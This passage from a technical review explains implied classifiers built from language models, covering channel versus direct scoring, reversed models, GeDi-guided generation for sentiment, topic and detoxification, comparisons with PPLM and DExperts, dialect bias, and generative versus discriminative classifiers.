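Min and colleagues also used the 16 examples to adjust a small number of parameters. When they learned only a few artificial tokens placed before the input, channel models averaged 61.7% and direct models 48.4%. Adjusting the output layer instead raised the direct models' average to 57.7%, and these models clearly outperformed channel models at telling subjective sentences from objective ones (86.3% against 75.5%). The channel models' advantage also shrank with more data. In tests on four of the datasets, direct models with an adjusted output layer were ahead at 64 examples and with the full training sets.

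The channel model did best when one label was missing from the training examples. On SST-2, direct models that had seen only one label in training gave that label every time and scored about 50%, while the channel model scored 85.5%. A direct model can learn to give the same answer whatever the text is, but a channel model still has to score the text after each label, including one it hasn't seen in training.

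### Larger models

Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *Gen-Z*, repeated the comparison without examples on newer models, the largest being Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They report macro-F1, which weights all labels equally, however rare. With GPT-J (six billion parameters), the SST-2 scores were 69.5 for direct scoring, 74.5 for corrected direct scoring and 80.0 for channel scoring, so the correction closed only about half of the gap between direct and channel scoring. In this simplest form, with one short description per label, channel scoring beat corrected direct scoring on 15 of the 17 datasets in their main comparison.

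Better label descriptions helped more than the choice of score. Adding the type of text to the label sentence raised the channel result on SST-2 to 87.1, and summing the text's probability over several paraphrases of that sentence raised it to 91.7. Direct scoring with labelled examples in the prompt and the random-word correction reached 94.0, but it did worse than *Gen-Z* on hate speech.

### Language models that run backwards

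Channel scoring is easy when the label comes before the text. It is harder when the hidden source is an answer and the observed text is a question, because ordinary language models learn from text in which questions normally come before answers. One solution is to put the answer in a prompt and ask for the question that led to it. Another is to train a model on reversed text, so that it predicts each token from the ones that follow it. This model processes the answer first and then gives a probability for each token of the question, from last to first.

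The chain rule applies in both directions, so a perfect forward model and a perfect reversed model would assign the same probability to every text. Real models come close. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained from scratch learn both directions equally well, while *Reversal Blessing* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured a training loss 2.1% to 2.4% higher for reversed models.

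In *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) used reversed models to choose among answers. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 answers to each of 805 questions, a scoring model picked one, and a version of GPT-4 compared it with its own answer and judged which was better. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the chosen answer won, adjusted for length.

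| How the answer was chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single answer, no choice | 24.4 |
| Forward model, answer given question | 24.3 |
| Gemini's own probability for the answer | 27.1 |
| Forward model prompted to score the question given the answer | 29.2 |
| Reversed model, question given answer | 32.4 |

The forward and reversed scoring models had the same design and training data. Switching from scoring the answer to scoring the question added about five points, and training in reverse added another three.

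The direction of scoring made a much larger difference when Yerram and colleagues looked for the sentence in a news article that best supported a line of its summary. Scoring the summary line given each sentence led to similarity scores of 45.0 for a forward model and 53.2 for a reversed one. Scoring each sentence given the summary line led to 9.3 and 7.6. The sentences differ in length and in how ordinary their wording is, which affects their probabilities, while the summary line is the same text every time. Dividing each sentence's probability by its probability without the summary would also correct for these differences, but the forward baselines didn't include that correction, so part of the gain may be another case of what Min and colleagues found on SST-2.

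The results of Zhang and colleagues at Apple fit this explanation. They trained matched forward and reversed models with two and eight billion parameters and tested them on eleven multiple-choice benchmarks. The reversed models did better on four and worse on seven. At eight billion parameters, reversal raised accuracy from 45.0% to 48.4% on OpenBookQA and from 39.2% to 45.0% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 71.6% to 49.2% on HellaSwag. The correction that Holtzman and colleagues applied to GPT-3 also helped on the first two and badly hurt on HellaSwag. Both the reversed score and Holtzman's corrected score leave out how probable the answer is on its own. When Zhang and colleagues put that prior back into the reversed score, as Bayes' rule requires, average accuracy fell from 41.8% to 35.9%, or to 38.7% with an adjustment for length. They suspect that language models estimate this prior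 badly.

They also tested whether some problems are easier in one direction by training models only on four-digit multiplication. With the product written last, the forward model picked the right product from four options 99.8% of the time. The reversed model, which had to score the two factors given the product, was right 59.7% of the time. Several pairs of numbers can have the same product, so the factors are harder to predict. With the product written first, the reversed model scored 100% and the forward model 97.8%. Under Bayes' rule, the two directions are equivalent, but a trained network can be much better at one of them.

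Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, combine the directions in a single score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\log p(x\mid y)$$

By Bayes' rule, this equals $\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p(y)$, plus a term that is the same for every answer. It is the direct score at $\lambda=0$ and pointwise mutual information at $\lambda=1$. $\lambda$ therefore sets how much of the answer's own log-probability to subtract.

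Yin and colleagues trained a reversed model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned it on mathematics and used this score to choose among 64 solutions by other models. With solutions from QwenMath, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more of the 30 problems. On a set of easier school problems, it rose from 95.6% to 96.1%. In one example, the solution the forward model ranked highest didn't account for a download having to restart. The reversed model gave the question a low probability after that solution, much as a channel model penalises a translation with a missing phrase. But they compared their method only with taking the most probable continuation at each step and with choosing a solution at random. They didn't compare it with a trained verifier, and a simple majority vote among the 64 answers might have done as well.

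### Does the advantage persist in current models?

None of these experiments tests a leading model of 2026. The reversed models that Zhang and Yin trained have at most eight billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues say it is an open question whether the benefit would grow or level off with size.

Two results give reason to expect a smaller benefit. Min and colleagues found that the channel model's advantage disappeared as labelled data increased. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares several ways of getting an answer from a model, including scoring each option's text or label and letting the model write freely. No method was best for every model, and the choice seemed to matter more for weaker models.

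The comparison is also harder to run on current assistants, because many companies don't give users the probabilities that either score requires. Kumar and colleagues excluded models trained to follow instructions, arguing that this training mostly teaches them to produce a label from a text, so testing how well they predict the text from the label would be unfair.

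## How does GeDi classify every possible next token at once?

The classifiers described so far score finished texts. GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", applies an implied classifier to a text while another language model is still generating it, and uses the results to steer that model towards an attribute such as a positive tone.

Steering happens each time the model chooses a token. Suppose GPT-2 has written "The party was" and the text should be positive. A program then needs the probability that "The party was amazing" belongs to a positive text, and the same probability for "The party was awful" and for every other next token in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

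A discriminative classifier computes p(label | text) for one text per run, so using it to choose a single token would take 50,257 runs, one for each token in the vocabulary. A conditional language model needs two runs, one after the code "positive" and one after "negative", each of which gives the probability of every token. Bayes' rule then turns each token's pair of probabilities into a posterior with a little arithmetic. If both classifiers are networks of the same size, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 25,000. For a finished text, the discriminative classifier requires less computation because it needs one run instead of two.

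Krause and colleagues illustrate this with invented probabilities for the word after "The party was". The guide, the conditional language model that does the steering, has learned from film reviews.

| Next word | Probability under "positive" | Probability under "negative" | Posterior for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
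| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

These posteriors assume equal priors and leave out any evidence from the earlier words, which the full algorithm includes.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) also classifies unfinished texts, but with a discriminative predictor, trained on partial texts to estimate whether the finished text will have the attribute. An implied classifier's posterior for a partial text is likewise the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, at least if its probabilities are exact. For example, the probability of "The party was awful" under "positive" is the share of positive texts that begin with those words, so the posterior is the share of texts with that beginning that are positive.

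### One step of the algorithm

GeDi combines a base model, which writes the text, with a guide that has a code $c$ for the wanted attribute and an anti-code $\bar c$ for its opposite. In most of their experiments, Krause and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, as the base model. The guide was a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 they had trained further on labelled texts. Both models must share a vocabulary because the algorithm combines their probabilities token by token.

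The program keeps two running products, the probability of the text so far under $c$ and under $\bar c$. At each step it multiplies them by the guide's next-token probabilities to get the probability of the extended text $x_{1:t}$ under each code, for every candidate token $x_t$. It doesn't need to recompute the earlier factors because the products already include them. Bayes' rule, with $c$ and $\bar c$ as the only two codes, then gives the posterior probability of $c$ for each candidate.

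In a long text, this posterior stops being useful. Suppose the odds from the text so far are a billion to one in favour of "positive". A candidate token that is a hundred times more probable under "negative" only lowers those odds to ten million to one, so its posterior is still 0.9999999. Almost every other candidate also has a posterior close to 1, so the differences between them are too small to guide generation.

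Krause and colleagues therefore use length normalisation, which divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens before comparing the codes. Their preprint of October 2020 gives the fullest version of the formula:

$$P(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{\sum_{c'\in\{c,\bar c\}}P(c')\,P(x_{1:t}\mid c')^{\alpha/t}},\qquad P(c)=\frac{e^{b_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{b_{c'}}}$$

The scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly the average evidence per token counts. The class bias $b_c$ is an adjustable number representing the prior, and the preprint also uses it to keep texts from ending too early. The 2021 published version omits $\alpha$, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 1$, and leaves out the prior because both classes were equally common in training. In both versions, the result is not the exact posterior given by Bayes' rule.

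The program then multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by this posterior, raised to a power $\omega$, and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

$$P_w(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\;\propto\;P_{LM}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;P(c\mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

If $\omega$ were 1 and all the probabilities were exact, this would be Bayes' rule applied to the next token, and the base model would generate text as if it had been trained only on texts with the attribute. A larger $\omega$ exaggerates the attribute.

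Suppose the base model gives "awful" a probability of 0.3 and "fine" a probability of 0.7, and the posteriors for "positive" are 0.2 and 0.6. With $\omega=2$, the products are 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012 and 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.252. Dividing each by their sum, 0.264, gives 0.955 for "fine" and 0.045 for "awful", down from 0.3 without the guide.

Krause and colleagues set $\omega$ to 30 for sentiment, 90 for steering GPT-3 away from toxic text and 150 for topics. Such large values make sense because length normalisation keeps the posteriors of different candidates close together. Suppose the target is "positive", the text so far gives no evidence either way, and a candidate token is five times as probable under "negative". As the hundredth token, it lowers the posterior only from 0.5 to 0.496. Compared with a neutral token, its weight would fall by less than 2% with $\omega=2$ and by about 22% with $\omega=30$.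 As the second token, it would lower the posterior to 0.31, and $\omega=30$ would cut its weight by a factor of more than a million. The weighting therefore steers much more strongly at the start of a text than later on.

A filter then removes some tokens. It ranks the candidates by posterior and keeps them, starting with the highest, until their weighted probabilities add up to at least $1-\rho$. For sentiment, $\rho$ was 0.7, so the kept tokens need a total probability of only 0.3. In the example with two words, "fine" has the higher posterior and its probability of 0.955 is above 0.3, so the filter removes "awful". The preprint's filter also keeps any token whose posterior is above a threshold $\tau$. Length normalisation doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the filter's ranking is as informative at the hundredth token as at the second.

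Finally, the program picks one of the remaining tokens, either the most probable one or one drawn at random. It then multiplies each running total by the guide's probability for that token and repeats the process for the next token.

The published version tested the weighting and the filter separately, adjusting each so that the texts were about equally fluent. A separate classifier judged that 96% of texts had the requested sentiment with both parts, 95% with the filter alone, and 86% with the weighting alone, even at $\omega=600$. For toxicity, the weighting alone did better than the filter alone, with 13% of texts toxic compared with 24%. With both parts, 8% were toxic.

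Krause and colleagues also tried a discriminative classifier small enough to run on every token in the vocabulary. It was slightly slower than GeDi and steered less well, with 73% of texts showing the requested sentiment and 18% toxic. This is evidence against very small classifiers, but it doesn't show how well a large one would steer if it were run on all 50,257 possible next tokens at each step.

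### What the two codes have in common cancels out

In the toy example, "cinematic" is the most probable next word under both codes because the guide was trained on film reviews. Text generated directly from the guide would soon be about films. But "cinematic" is equally probable under both codes, so its posterior is 0.5 and GeDi does not promote it.

The algebra is short. Suppose the guide's probability for a token is the product of two factors, $k$ for how typical the token is of film reviews in general and $s_c$ for how well it fits the sentiment $c$. With equal priors,

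$$\frac{k\,s_c}{k\,s_c+k\,s_{\bar c}}=\frac{s_c}{s_c+s_{\bar c}}$$

The factor $k$ cancels, and it would also cancel after length normalisation. The base model determines what the text is about, and the guide affects it only through the difference between its predictions under the two codes.

Krause and colleagues tested this on the openings of 50 book chapters. Each model continued every opening twice, once to produce positive text and once to produce negative text, and three people rated each continuation from 1 to 5. The table lists the same guide twice, once writing the text itself and once steering GPT-2 XL. The last column gives label fidelity, the share of texts that a separate classifier assigns to the requested label.

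| | Positivity | Resemblance to a book | Fluency | Label fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.16 | 4.45 | 4.35 | – |
| Guide writing directly, positive | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.83 | 62% |
| GeDi, positive | 3.73 | 4.18 | 4.43 | 96% |
| Guide writing directly, negative | 2.30 | 2.70 | 3.68 | 76% |
| GeDi, negative | 2.15 | 4.21 | 4.06 | 96% |

When the guide wrote directly, the raters thought 61% of its texts resembled film reviews, compared with less than 5% of GeDi's. One chapter opens with a woman inviting her visitors to sit down. The guide turned this into a review within a sentence or so, with the web formatting codes of its training data, while GeDi continued the scene and made the woman angry. Similarly, 27% of CTRL's texts resembled the Amazon reviews from which it had learned sentiment.

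The cancellation is incomplete and has drawbacks. Anything more common under one code than the other stays in the posterior, whether or not it relates to the attribute. GeDi's negative texts were less fluent than those of unguided GPT-2 XL and slightly less like books, and both differences were statistically significant.

### Speed

The main competitor in these experiments was the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019. It attaches a small classifier to the base model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute. Before generating each token, PPLM calculates and applies up to ten changes to those states to make the wanted label more probable.

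On one graphics processor, GPT-2 XL needed 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. A text of 256 tokens therefore took about 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM. In the book experiment, the two methods were about equally good at making texts positive when they always chose the most probable token, and GeDi was better at making them negative.

GeDi was also faster than PPLM in later timings, though by very different amounts. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that GeDi took 0.276 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation and PPLM took 25.39, a factor of 92. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) ran both systems with their default settings. For sentiment, GeDi took 2.84 seconds per text and PPLM took 37.42. For topics, GeDi took 3.15 seconds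 and PPLM took 11.71. This second comparison gave PPLM a speed advantage, because PPLM steered a much smaller GPT-2 model while GeDi steered GPT-2 XL.

GeDi also needs less access to the base model than PPLM does, because it uses only the output probabilities. Krause and colleagues were therefore able to steer GPT-3, a model about 500 times the size of the guide, through OpenAI's online service. The service returned probabilities for only the 100 most probable tokens, so they set the rest to zero and steered harder to compensate.

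### Detoxification

Krause and colleagues trained a guide to steer models away from toxic language, using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic online comments labelled with the codes "dirty" and "clean". They then had several models continue 5,000 sentence openings from the web and scored the continuations with Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. In a second test, people judged continuations of 100 harmless openings that often lead GPT-2 XL to write something toxic. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

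| | GPT-2 XL alone | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic openings, most probable tokens | 79 | 71 | 67 |
| Toxic openings, worst of ten random texts | 98 | 94 | 89 |
| Non-toxic openings, most probable tokens | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-toxic openings, worst of ten random texts | 25 | 15 | 4 |
| Human judges, most probable tokens | 60 | 28 | 27 |
| Human judges, random texts | 49 | 30 | 16 |

GeDi clearly reduces toxicity when the opening is harmless, but two thirds of the continuations are toxic even with GeDi when the opening is already toxic. The results for GPT-3 are similar. Human judges found 57% of its texts toxic without GeDi and 21% with it, with no significant loss of fluency.

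In the automatic test, the guide wrote more toxic text on its own than GPT-2 XL did without a guide. Under the code "clean", it produced toxic text after 83% of toxic openings and 10% of non-toxic ones, compared with 79% and 5% for GPT-2 XL. A plausible reason is that it had learned to write like people who argue online, whose clean comments are still harsher than ordinary web text. When used as a guide, the same network reduced toxicity because the harshness shared by clean and toxic comments cancelled out.

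### Topics the guide has never seen

For topics, Krause and colleagues use a pair of codes, "true" and "false", to mark whether a text matches a named topic. The guide's input is the code, then the topic's name, then the text. During training, half the texts come with their real topic after "true" and half with a wrong topic after "false". To steer towards sport, the program uses "true" as the code, "false" as the anti-code and "sports" as the first word after each.

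The guide therefore learns whether a word describes a text, so it can be tried with words that were never topics in training. To test this, Krause and colleagues used news stories on four topics to train four guides, each on only three of the topics. They then used a classifier trained on all four topics to measure how often the generated text matched the requested topic.

| Requested topic | GPT-2 XL alone | GeDi, topic in training | GeDi, topic held out | Guide writing directly, topic held out |
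|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 72% | 30% | 28% |
| Sports | 6% | 91% | 62% | 12% |
| Business | 4% | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| Science | 68% | 83% | 84% | 50% |

On average, GeDi reached 75% on topics from its training and 53% on held-out ones, while GPT-2 XL matched the requested topic by chance 25% of the time. Most of the gain on unseen topics comes from sport and business. The gain for "world" is only eight points, perhaps because the word alone gives little information about what a world news story contains. GPT-2 XL wrote about science more than half the time without any steering, so GeDi's 84% on that topic is a smaller improvement than it seems.

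The guide could do this because it began as an ordinary GPT-2 and had already learned how words such as "sports" are related to other words. There would be no reason to expect a network trained from scratch on three topics to respond sensibly to a fourth. Steering towards a topic also doesn't make the text more accurate. The published sample for "history" describes King Richard II as a descendant of Henry VIII, although Richard died in 1400 and Henry was born in 1491.

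### Training the guide to classify as well

Ordinary training makes each text more probable under its own code. It never checks whether the text is less probable under the other code, although the posterior depends on the comparison. The preprint therefore adds a second term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The generative loss, for $N$ texts with lengths $T_i$ and codes $c^{(i)}$, is

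$$L_g=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\log P(x^{(i)}\mid c^{(i)})}{N\,T_i}$$

The discriminative loss penalises a low posterior for the correct code, using the length-normalised formula:

$$L_d=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(c^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})$$

Hybrid training minimises a weighted average of the two:

$$L=\lambda L_g+(1-\lambda)L_d$$

Krause and colleagues compared $\lambda=0.6$ with $\lambda=1$, which makes the training purely generative. The scale $\alpha$ and the class biases appear only in the discriminative loss $L_d$, so training without that loss doesn't adjust them. This is consistent with the published version, which trains guides on $L_g$ alone and omits the scale and biases.

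Hybrid training made the guides more accurate as classifiers but worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. The discriminative loss rewards any shift in probability that separates the codes, even if it makes the predictions fit real text less well. Purely generative training doesn't reward such shifts.

Better classification sometimes also helped the model generate text that matched a requested label. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Hybrid training raised label fidelity on it from 75.3% to 81.8%. The relation between two sentences can depend on a single "not", which contributes very little to the generative loss, so one would expect the extra loss term to help here.

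When used for steering, the purely generative guide controlled sentiment at least as strongly as the hybrid one, but its label fidelity on topics was 61%, compared with 74% for the hybrid. The published version omits this comparison. In a different experiment in that version, purely generative guides averaged 75% on topics they were trained on, so generative training alone doesn't prevent good control of topics.

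A hybrid guide is a weaker test of the idea that a text generator is also a classifier. It still classifies by comparing the text's probability under each code, but the discriminative loss trains it to identify the code from the text. If it classifies well, that loss may be the reason.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Liu and colleagues argue that converting the guide's probabilities into a posterior is an unnecessary detour. Their method, DExperts, uses two separately trained language models, an "expert" on wanted text and an "anti-expert" on unwanted text, and multiplies the base model's probabilities by the ratio between them:

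$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;P_{LM}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, which DExperts sets to 2 for detoxification. The formula resembles GeDi's. If $R$ is the odds of the wanted code, GeDi's posterior is $R/(1+R)$. When $R$ is small, this is close to $R$, so both methods penalise a bad candidate in much the same way. When $R$ is large, the posterior is close to its maximum of 1, so GeDi hardly distinguishes between a good candidate and an excellent one. The ratio in DExperts has no maximum. It also depends only on the current token, so the steering doesn't weaken as the text gets longer.

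They tested both methods on 10,000 harmless openings, with GPT-2 Large as the base model. Each model generated 25 short continuations per opening. The table gives the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation, and the perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 XL, a rough measure of fluency.

| | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
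| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The small experts have 124 million parameters each, about a third as many as GeDi's guide, so guide size can't explain the gap. Liu and colleagues also retrained GeDi's sentiment guide on their own data and found that this made it slightly less effective, so the training data probably doesn't explain the sentiment results, where DExperts was also ahead. The perplexities are harder to compare because GeDi ran with its recommended penalty on repeated words, which can raise perplexity by itself.

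In *PG-CE* (2025), which introduces a dataset for controlled text generation, GeDi and DExperts were more evenly matched. After non-toxic openings, the probability of toxic output was 38.2% for plain GPT-2, 24.8% with GeDi and 10.0% with DExperts. After toxic openings, it was 84.2% for plain GPT-2, 34.2% with GeDi and 42.2% with DExperts. GeDi again had the highest perplexity in both cases, at 47.4 after toxic openings, four times that of plain GPT-2.

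Lorandi and Belz reran twelve systems on the same four sets of openings and judged each text with three classifiers instead of one. On average, 91.2% of GeDi's texts had the requested sentiment and 84.0% had the requested topic, close to the highest scores of 92.6% and 84.3%. GeDi's sentiment score was 95.0%, 97.6% or 81.0%, depending on the classifier. It was almost perfect at producing negative texts and less reliable with positive ones. Its texts had the greatest variety of word sequences for both attributes, but they were among the least fluent, even on a measure that allows for rare words.

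DExperts scored only 50.4% on sentiment in that study. With two possible sentiments, a system would score about 50% if the steering had no effect. The original DExperts paper reported about 95% on one of the same sets of openings, using a different classifier. A fault in the rerun therefore seems at least as likely as a failure of the method, so this study doesn't show that GeDi is better than DExperts.

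The study also includes Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter chat model instructed in plain English. It got the sentiment right 90.7% of the time and the topic 55.6%. It was faster than GeDi but needed 138 GB of memory, compared with GeDi's 9.4 GB. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models follow instructions far better, so GeDi may not outperform them on topics.

### Minority dialects

Cancellation removes only what is equally common under both codes, and the two classes in toxicity data differ in more than toxicity. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" occur more often in the toxic class. An implied classifier treats these words and this dialect like any other evidence of toxicity.

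In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on GeDi and three other methods. They computed the steered model's perplexity on harmless tweets in African-American English and on versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. Without steering, the perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. As they increased $\omega$, the ratio rose to almost 400.

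They had to lower $\omega$ from its default of 30 to 0.3 for their main comparison of perplexities, because the default made them nearly infinite. A text's perplexity depends on every token in it, including tokens that strong steering makes almost impossible. A model can therefore have an enormous perplexity on text it didn't generate and still produce readable text, so the ratio of 400 overstates how much worse GeDi's output would look to a reader.

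In a test with human judges, the models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and the judges compared the results with those of plain GPT-2. More than 80% found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the opening. They preferred GeDi on relevance only half as often for openings in African-American English as for the others. GeDi continued one such opening, about a man disrespecting a woman, with a string of words that had no discernible meaning.

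The other methods that changed the model or its output probabilities showed the same bias, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the labelled data rather than any one algorithm. GeDi also has a setting, $\omega$, that strengthens whatever distinguishes the two classes, including the dialect. Automatic scores can hide this bias because toxicity classifiers also tend to overrate the toxicity of minority dialects, so avoiding the dialect may improve a guide's detoxification score.

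## Are implied classifiers as accurate as classifiers trained for the job?

In most direct comparisons, a discriminative classifier trained for the job makes fewer mistakes than an implied classifier once it has many thousands of labelled examples, but the implied classifier often does better with a few hundred or fewer. Min and colleagues saw a similar crossover as they gave GPT-2 more labelled examples. The pattern is older than neural language models and is easiest to explain with naive Bayes and logistic regression.

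### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) questioned the common view that discriminative classifiers are almost always better than generative ones. They quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's argument for that view, which is that one should solve the classification problem directly and never solve a more general problem, such as modelling the text, as an intermediate step.

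Naive Bayes and logistic regression make a fair comparison because they use the same form of rule, which adds up one weight per feature and picks a label by the sign of the total. Naive Bayes sets each weight separately, from how often the feature occurs under each label, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to predict the training labels as well as possible.

With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, because both methods choose from the same set of rules and logistic regression finds the best one. (The proof applies only to a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of training errors.) Suppose film reviews that mention Hong Kong tend to be positive. "Hong" and "Kong" nearly always occur together, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice. Logistic regression can correct for this by giving each word half the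 weight.

But naive Bayes can get close to its own error floor with far fewer examples. With $n$ features and two labels, it estimates $2n$ probabilities, and each estimate is a simple frequency. If there are $m$ training texts per label, the chance that a particular estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2m}$. The chance that any of the $2n$ estimates is off by that much is then at most $4ne^{-2\varepsilon^2m}$, which is no more than $\delta$ if

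$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{4n}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 features, about 2,260 texts per label are enough to be 95% sure that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, and with a million features, about 3,640 are enough. Logistic regression can require a thousand times as many examples for the same increase in features, because the number needed to guarantee an error close to the lowest it can reach grows in proportion to $n$, the number of features.

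Accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate labels, because many small errors can add up. Ng and Jordan therefore need further assumptions:

- Neither label is very rare, and no feature has a probability very close to 0 or 1 under either label, where a small error would change the logarithm a lot.
- A fixed share of the features differ in frequency between the labels, so that the total evidence grows with $n$.
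- Few texts have a total close to zero, where a small error could change the label.

The third assumption holds for large $n$ if the first two do and the features really are independent given the label. Ordinary text fits these conditions badly, because most words are rare under every label and most have little to do with sentiment or toxicity. The theorem suggests what to expect from text classifiers but does not guarantee it.

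On 15 standard datasets, most of them not text, the results largely matched the theory. Naive Bayes tended to do better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets too small to show what would happen with more examples.

The head start depends on how simple the generative model is. In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with a generative method and found no such advantage. Ng and Jordan point out that Efron's generative model also estimated how every pair of features varies together, which takes at least about $n$ examples.

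A conditional language model is not simple in this sense, because training has to adjust millions of parameters or more together. The theorem therefore doesn't show that it needs fewer training examples. It also doesn't assume that words are independent, so the argument for a higher error floor doesn't apply in the same way. If it learned the exact probabilities, it would be the Bayes classifier, and no other classifier could be more accurate. Only experiments can show whether either half of the pattern holds for conditional language models.

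### Recurrent networks

Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran such experiments with LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. Their discriminative model averages the network's internal states over the text and predicts the label from the average. One of their two generative models is a single network shared by all labels, with a learned list of numbers for each label as its control code. The other uses a separate network for each label. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, after training on the full datasets of 115,000 to 1.4 million texts.

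| | AG News (4 topics) | Yelp Full (5 star ratings) | Yelp Binary | DBPedia (14 types of article) | Yahoo (10 topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative LSTM | 92.1 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 73.7 |
| Generative, shared | 90.6 | 52.7 | 88.2 | 95.4 | 69.3 |
| Generative, separate | 90.7 | 51.9 | 90.0 | 94.8 | 70.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 90.0 | 51.4 | 86.0 | 96.0 | 68.7 |

The discriminative model was more accurate on every dataset, with the largest margin on star ratings and the smallest on news topics. Although the generative networks take word order into account, they were only slightly more accurate than naive Bayes on several datasets and less accurate on DBPedia.

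With 5 to 1,000 training examples per label, the shared generative model instead beat the discriminative one in almost all cases on every dataset except AG News. So the pattern that Ng and Jordan found also appeared in networks far more complex than naive Bayes.

The difference was much larger when the models learned the labels one after another, without revisiting earlier examples. On AG News, the shared generative model reached 90.2% and the discriminative model 40.5%. On Yelp Full and Yahoo, which have five and ten labels, the discriminative model scored 20.0% and 10.0%, no better than guessing. Like the direct models that Min and colleagues trained on a single label, it had learned to give every example the latest label.

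The shared model had an advantage in this test because it had already seen texts from the later classes. Yogatama and colleagues first trained it on all the texts without their labels, then froze it and learned only two lists of numbers for each new label. The separate networks had no such advance training and still scored 90.7% on AG News, so it can't be the main reason for the gap.

They also tested labels with no training examples by removing one label's texts from the training data. They represented each label by a ready-made word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings. The discriminative model never predicted the missing label. The generative model was usually right when it predicted that label, but it found only about 1% of the texts with that label.

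To improve on this, they added to the model's training data the texts it had assigned to the missing label. The model then found 83% of the sports stories in AG News, but only 0.4% of the health questions in Yahoo and none of the DBPedia articles about office holders. They acknowledge that a discriminative model could also learn the missing label from these texts. The model's advantage without any examples of the label is therefore very small.

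A generative model can also help detect texts that fit none of its labels, because the denominator of Bayes' rule is the probability of the text. When Yogatama and colleagues trained a model on three of the four AG News topics, texts on the missing topic tended to have a lower probability than texts on the three topics it was trained on.

### Transformers trained from scratch

LSTMs have since given way to transformers, which GPT-2 and nearly all later language models use. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa and colleagues trained five kinds of transformer classifier at three model sizes, on nine datasets and with seven amounts of training data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 runs. Only one of the five kinds, the autoregressive model that reads the label first, is an implied classifier. Its main discriminative competitor was an encoder, which reads the whole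 text at once and predicts the label.

With 12 layers, the label-first model beat the encoder with few training examples, starting from 128. Its lead shrank as the data grew, and the encoder was ahead on the full datasets, which range from about 7,000 to 120,000 texts.

With only one layer, the early lead disappeared. Every method performed close to chance when data were scarce, and only the encoder improved much with more data. This is probably because predicting every word of a text is much harder than predicting one label, and a very small network can't do it well enough to pick up the differences between labels.

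With 12 layers and full data, a third method was best: a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words and treats the label as one of them. It has to learn about the text as well as the label, much as GeDi's hybrid training combines two aims. With six layers and little data, the best method was a diffusion model, which learns to restore a text from which more and more words are missing. Both models predict the label directly, so their success is not evidence for using Bayes' rule.

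### Damaged text

Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts by dropping tokens at random or replacing them with random ones. The table gives the percentage of tokens they had to damage before a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 10%, so a higher percentage means the model tolerated more damage.

| | 12 layers, dropped | 12 layers, replaced | 6 layers, dropped | 6 layers, replaced |
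|---|---|---|---|---|
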